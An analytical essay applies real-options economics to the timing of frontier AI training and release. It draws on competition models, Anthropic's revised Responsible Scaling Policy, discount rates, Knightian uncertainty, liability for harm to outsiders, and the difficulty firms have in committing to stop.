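In Tan's model, the first release ends the game. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies releases that a firm can withdraw. Each of two firms can release its system in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. Private tests miss some unsafe systems. The two firms' risks are correlated because developers build their systems in similar ways. Project value doesn't move randomly in this model, but waiting still has value because of information.

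Premature release is easiest to see when tests are perfect. Suppose a safe system earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs its developer 10 in liability, and the chance of its being unsafe is 10%. Releasing early then loses 0.1 on average and teaches the firm nothing that a test wouldn't. The two firms together would do best to wait. But a firm that enters first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later. With independent risks, both systems are safe 81% of the time, and the outcome depends on the size of the head start:

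- If the first firm keeps 70% of the market instead of 50%, its head start is worth 0.16. That outweighs the loss of 0.1, so both firms release early.
- At 60%, the head start is worth 0.08, which isn't enough to justify going alone. But if both firms release early they split the first-period loss, and each bears only 0.05. Each firm therefore releases if it expects the other to, and waits if it expects the other to wait.
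- At 55%, the head start is worth 0.04 and both firms wait.

Choi and colleagues attribute early release in the middle case to fear of missing out. Correlated risks make a race more likely because a firm with a safe system will more often face a rival whose system is also safe, and the firm has more to gain from a head start.

With less accurate tests, the firms may release too little. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 20% chance of being unsafe. Liability is 6, tests catch 70% of unsafe systems, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. The model gives each firm these expected profits over the two periods:

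| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Firm waits | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The firm earns more by waiting, whatever the rival does. If the rival releases, the firm learns whether its own system is safe without having to release it. So both wait and earn 0.09 each, though they would earn 0.20 each if they released together.

"Too little" here means too little to maximize the firms' joint profits. The firms bear only part of the harm they cause, and Choi and colleagues find that when the total harm is large, society is usually best off if neither firm releases early, so free-riding may protect the public in that case. The results also depend on a withdrawn release causing no further harm, so they don't apply to published model weights.

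### Waiting periods and pauses

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that doesn't use an option model, Qi (2026) argues that if competition causes premature release, requiring every developer to wait would backfire. Qi assumes that developers announce when a model is finished and stop improving it during the regulator's review, so they would respond to a mandatory delay by announcing earlier. In Qi's main example, competing firms release after 0.38 units of development time, compared with a social optimum of 2.64. A mandatory delay of 0.19 units would leave the release date unchanged but halve the development time, lowering quality from about 32% to 17% of its maximum.

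Qi notes that the result fails if developers can keep improving the model during the review, but it seems to fail even if they can't. The delay postpones the leader's and the follower's profits equally, so under the paper's payoffs it shouldn't change when firms announce. They would still finish the model at 0.38 and release it 0.19 later, with its quality unchanged. Qi's preferred policy, a minimum quality standard, doesn't depend on this result.

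Developers can also promise to wait. Anthropic did so in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer makes that promise independent of what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the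 pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Qi calls the change a direct confirmation that competition makes restraint untenable. But Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons, saying that it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. A company that simply wanted to avoid a costly pause could have given the same reasons.

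Anthropic's argument about rivals is close to Tan's case of a player who believes its own system is safer. Anthropic says it worries that pausing would leave the field to less careful developers, which amounts to claiming that holding back would add little or no safety. The argument would be much weaker if its pause led rivals to slow down too. The policy partly allows for this by committing Anthropic to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic kept an appendix of competitor-related commitments in version 3.4, from July 2026.

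## Which assumptions about financial options fail for frontier AI?

The buyer of a call option on a share can look up the share's price at any moment and estimate its volatility from past prices. The buyer can lose no more than the price of the option, and nobody else can exercise it first. An AI developer's rivals can act first. It is also doubtful that the developer can observe a model's value, estimate how volatile that value is, or cap its losses in advance.

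### No market price for the risk

Spanning means that traded assets can reproduce a project's risk. When it holds, market prices determine the value of the option, and nobody has to choose a discount rate. Pindyck demonstrates this with the widget factory, where the option to build was worth $386. Suppose an investor holds that option and also sells 8.5 widgets short, which means borrowing them, selling them now and buying them back next year. If the price rises to $150, the option is worth $850 and the widgets cost $1,275 to buy back. If the price falls to $50, the option is worthless and the widgets cost $425. The position is worth minus $425 in both cases, so it carries no risk and must earn the same 10% as any other safe investment. After the investor pays the lender of the widgets an $85 fee, the position earns 10% only if the option is worth $386 today.

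Pindyck expects spanning to hold for most commodities, and for manufactured goods whose prices move with some set of shares. He gives a new product unrelated to any existing one as a possible exception. A frontier AI system is partly such a product. Shares in chipmakers probably follow the demand for AI in general, so a developer could hedge some of that risk, but no traded asset tracks the chance that a particular unreleased model is unsafe. Market prices are even less help in valuing the benefits to society as a whole. McDonald and Siegel note that a government building a canal can't sell a claim on its future benefits, so V is the analysts' best guess at the gain in welfare.

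Without spanning, an analyst can still use dynamic programming, which compares investing now with the best plan for waiting, but must choose the discount rate. Pindyck warns that no theory determines the right rate without restrictive assumptions about investors' or managers' preferences.

The choice of discount rate can determine whether a firm should invest now or wait. With no growth and 20% volatility, raising the rate from 4% to 10% lowers the investment threshold from 2.0 to about 1.56 times the project's cost. But a higher rate also makes future profits worth less today, so the yearly profit needed to justify investing in a project that costs 100 rises from 8 to 15.6. A project that earns 12 a year is worth 300 at 4%, so the firm should invest, but only 120 at 10%, so it should wait.

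Thijssen (2006) argues that the discount factor is the most important choice in appraising an investment, and uses "good-deal bounds" where markets are incomplete. These bounds exclude values that would give investors implausibly high returns for the risk. The analyst gets a range of values instead of a single one, and for the project earning 12 a year, investing might be better at some values in the range and waiting at others.

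### Growth at or above the discount rate

The threshold formula works only if the project's expected growth is below the discount rate. Otherwise the firm never invests. To see why, suppose a project is worth 100, costs 100 and grows at 6% a year with no uncertainty, and the discount rate is 4%. A plan to invest in ten years is worth 55 today, and a plan to invest in 50 years is worth 258. However long the firm has waited, it gains by waiting longer. (McDonald and Siegel's 1982 draft has the firm investing at once in this case, which is a mistake.)

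Even if profits from AI grow by tens of percent a year, it doesn't follow that developers should never release anything, because the growth rate in the formula is that of V, which already includes expected future profits. Suppose a project earns profits at a rate of 1 a year, and they grow at 40% a year for five years and then stay level. At a 10% discount rate, the project is worth about 56 today, and that value initially rises at only about 8% a year. The value of a given stream of profits can't be expected to grow faster than the discount rate unless the project loses money in the meantime.

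Faster growth is possible if improvements in chips and algorithms would let the developer build something better by waiting. Even then, the advice to wait forever depends on assuming that the improvement never ends. Once progress slows enough, the developer should invest.

The risk of losing the opportunity can also restore a finite threshold for investing, because it adds to the discount rate. If the project with 6% growth had 20% volatility and a 10% chance each year that a rival ends the opportunity, the firm should invest once the project's value reaches 2.2 times its cost.

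*Pilot Early, Commit Late* finds that companies adopting AI have less reason to wait if a system installed today can benefit from later progress. In the paper's numerical example, the capability of the best available AI is 1 today and is expected to be 1.8 next period. If a system installed now captures 20% of the improvement, immediate deployment is worth −0.098 and a pilot is worth 0.117. If it captures 80%, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer loses little by launching an online service early if it can replace the underlying model later, but it can't replace weights it has already published.

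### Unknown odds

In the standard model, V moves in small steps with a known volatility, and the range of possible values widens the further ahead the firm looks. By contrast, good tests reduce uncertainty about a finished system's safety over time, because the system either has flaws or it doesn't. A single test result can also change the expected value of release abruptly. In the earlier release example, it goes from −110 before a perfect test to either 100 or −2,000 afterwards.

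An analyst can deal with this by replacing the random walk with probabilities that change as test results arrive. That still requires a starting probability, and people may not agree on one for a new kind of system. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known.

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (a 2002 working paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007) examines how Knightian uncertainty affects the timing of investment. Nishimura and Ozaki assume that a firm considers a set of possible odds and judges each plan by the worst of them. Suppose the widget firm believes only that the chance of a price rise is between 40% and 60%. At 40%, building now is worth $200 instead of $300, and waiting is worth $309 instead of $386. Both plans are worth less, but the advantage of waiting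 grows from $86 to $109, because a firm that waits spends nothing if the price falls.

In their main model, a firm with a patent decides when to build a factory. Its profits follow a random walk with a known volatility s, but their growth could be anything from a − ks to a + ks, where a is the firm's best estimate and k measures how unsure it is. A firm that plans for the worst uses a − ks. Nishimura and Ozaki prove that a larger k lowers the value of the finished project, the value of the option and the threshold V*. But it raises the yearly profit at which the firm invests, so the firm is more likely to wait. These figures follow from their formulas with a cost of 100, a discount rate of 4% and a best estimate of no growth:

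| | Threshold V* | Yearly profit needed to invest | Option value when yearly profit is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% volatility, growth known | 200 | 8.0 | 25 |
| 20% volatility, growth between −2% and 2% | 158 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 20% volatility, growth between −4% and 4% | 139 | 11.1 | 1.0 |
| 30% volatility, growth known | 276 | 11.1 | 36 |

In the last two rows, the firm needs the same yearly profit before it invests, but the option is worth 1 in one case and 36 in the other. Unknown odds can therefore justify a long delay without making the opportunity valuable.

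Unknown odds don't always favor delay, however. In Nishimura and Ozaki's model of job search, taking a job ends the uncertainty, and a worker who is less sure of the odds searches for less time. *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2011) found that unknown odds may speed up or delay a decision, depending on how much they affect the payoff from waiting and the payoff from acting. *The Worst Case for Real Options* (Trojanowska and Kort, 2010) showed that, for projects with a limited life, a dislike of unknown odds may speed up investment in the short run.

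Releasing an AI system, like building a factory, usually exposes the developer to uncertainty, which favors delay. But the developer may also be unable to estimate how likely its rivals are to take various actions while it waits. If the worst outcome of waiting is bad enough, planning for the worst case favors release.

Nishimura and Ozaki's version of unknown odds is also too mild for AI in one respect, because the same events must be impossible under all the odds the firm considers. Profits in the model never jump, so a sudden disaster remains impossible however unsure the firm is.

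Worst-case planning also depends heavily on which cases the planner includes. In the release example, waiting for a test is worthwhile only if the test catches more than 55% of unsafe systems. Suppose a developer knows only that its test catches between 40% and 80%. If it plans for the worst case of 40%, it will never release the system, but if it uses the midpoint of 60%, it will test the system and release it after a pass.

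### Losses that fall on other people

When a share option expires worthless, its holder bears the loss. In the canal problem, the harm falls on visitors to the park, and McDonald and Siegel include it in the cost because the government is deciding for everyone. A private AI developer has to count harm to outsiders only as far as that harm exposes it to liability or damages its reputation.

In the earlier example, the system has a 90% chance of being safe. If the developer receives the whole gain of 100 but would pay only 50 of the 2,000 in harm, releasing now is worth 90 − 5 = 85 to the developer, and waiting a year for a perfect test is worth 82. The developer therefore releases at once, although society would do better to wait. It would make the same choice if the harm were 20,000 and it still paid only 50.

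This developer would wait if its liability were above about 82, or 4% of the harm. That share is small because the test causes only a year's delay and removes the liability entirely. If the developer received only 40 of the 100 gain, it would wait even with a liability of 50, since it would give up less by waiting.

With a weaker test, liability has to be much higher. If the test catches only half of unsafe systems, the best outcome for society is that nobody releases the system. A liability just above 150 would persuade the developer to run the test, but the developer would still release the system if it passed. Preventing the release would take a liability above 1,800, or 90% of the harm. Few companies could pay for a very large disaster, and after one on the scale Tan considers, there might be nobody left to collect damages. A regulator with the power to block releases wouldn't depend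 on the developer's ability to pay, but it would need to know how good the test is.

Option theory can handle all of this if the analyst includes the harm to outsiders in the calculation. The best time for the developer to train or release a model may not be the best time for everyone else.

### The will to stop

An option protects its holder from a bad outcome only if the holder declines to use it. Adner and Levinthal argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that many staged projects don't qualify as real options for this reason. The holder of a share option can compare two prices on the expiry date and let the option lapse. A research project usually has no expiry date, and its managers can respond to a failure by trying another technique or another market. A failed trial shows only that one approach didn't work with the time and money available. Nobody can prove that the project will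 never succeed, so managers can always argue for continuing.

Adner and Levinthal also distinguish "holding the option" from "being the option". Senior executives hold many projects and can drop one without much consequence, but ending it may damage the careers of the managers who run it. At one technology company, Adner and Levinthal heard "death row" used for projects that kept surviving after the company had formally marked them for closure.

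In Pindyck's example of a two-stage project, a firm that always finishes what it starts loses money on average. The project is worth starting only if the firm has more than a one-in-three chance of stopping when it should.

Frontier AI development has the features that worry Adner and Levinthal. After a disappointing training run, a team can propose more data, a longer run or a different use for the model. After a failed safety test, a developer can similarly change the system and try again. Suppose a test catches 80% of unsafe systems, and a developer whose system fails makes superficial changes and retests it, up to three attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe system has a 49% chance of passing at least once, so the whole procedure catches only 51% of unsafe systems, below the 55% needed in the release example.

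Adner and Levinthal propose fixing the goals, deadlines and conditions for stopping in advance. They accept that the firm may then have to abandon useful discoveries made along the way. They also doubt that a whole firm can bind itself like this, since keeping the commitment may no longer be rational when the time comes. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, which is consistent with that doubt.

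The *Academy of Management Review* printed several replies alongside the article. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that a project can also be valuable because the firm can expand it, redirect it or use what it learned elsewhere. They compare a firm to a ship looking for gold up an uncharted river. The captain has to revise the plan along the way, and rules fixed before departure would ignore what the crew had learned. They blame failures such as the Iridium satellite phone project on poor discipline rather than on the theory. They suggest making stopping easier through measures such as public spending limits and separating the people who start a project from those who evaluate it.

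Other replies were more optimistic about firms' ability to stop. *Real options pricing and organizations* (Kogut and Kulatilaka, 2004) suggests that organizations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, because ignoring options is costly. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that the organizations that keep funding failing projects are mainly outside the unregulated for-profit sector.

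In their answer, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal object that the replies treat a strategic tradeoff as just an implementation problem. A firm that stays free to pursue whatever it discovers becomes less able to stop efficiently. Adner's *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (2007) describes a process of "rational escalation" when costs are sunk. Because past spending no longer counts, finishing a project can be worth the remaining cost even if starting it was a mistake.

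The exchange was mostly about concepts and offered little evidence. McGrath and colleagues themselves cite a study by Jeffrey Reuer and Michael Leiblein, which found that firms operating internationally did not limit their losses in the way option theory suggests.

An open-ended research program gains a lot from the freedom to change direction, and it fits the option model poorly. The release of a finished model fits better, because the developer can choose the test, the pass mark and the number of attempts before seeing any results, and can have people outside the team that built the model decide whether it passed.
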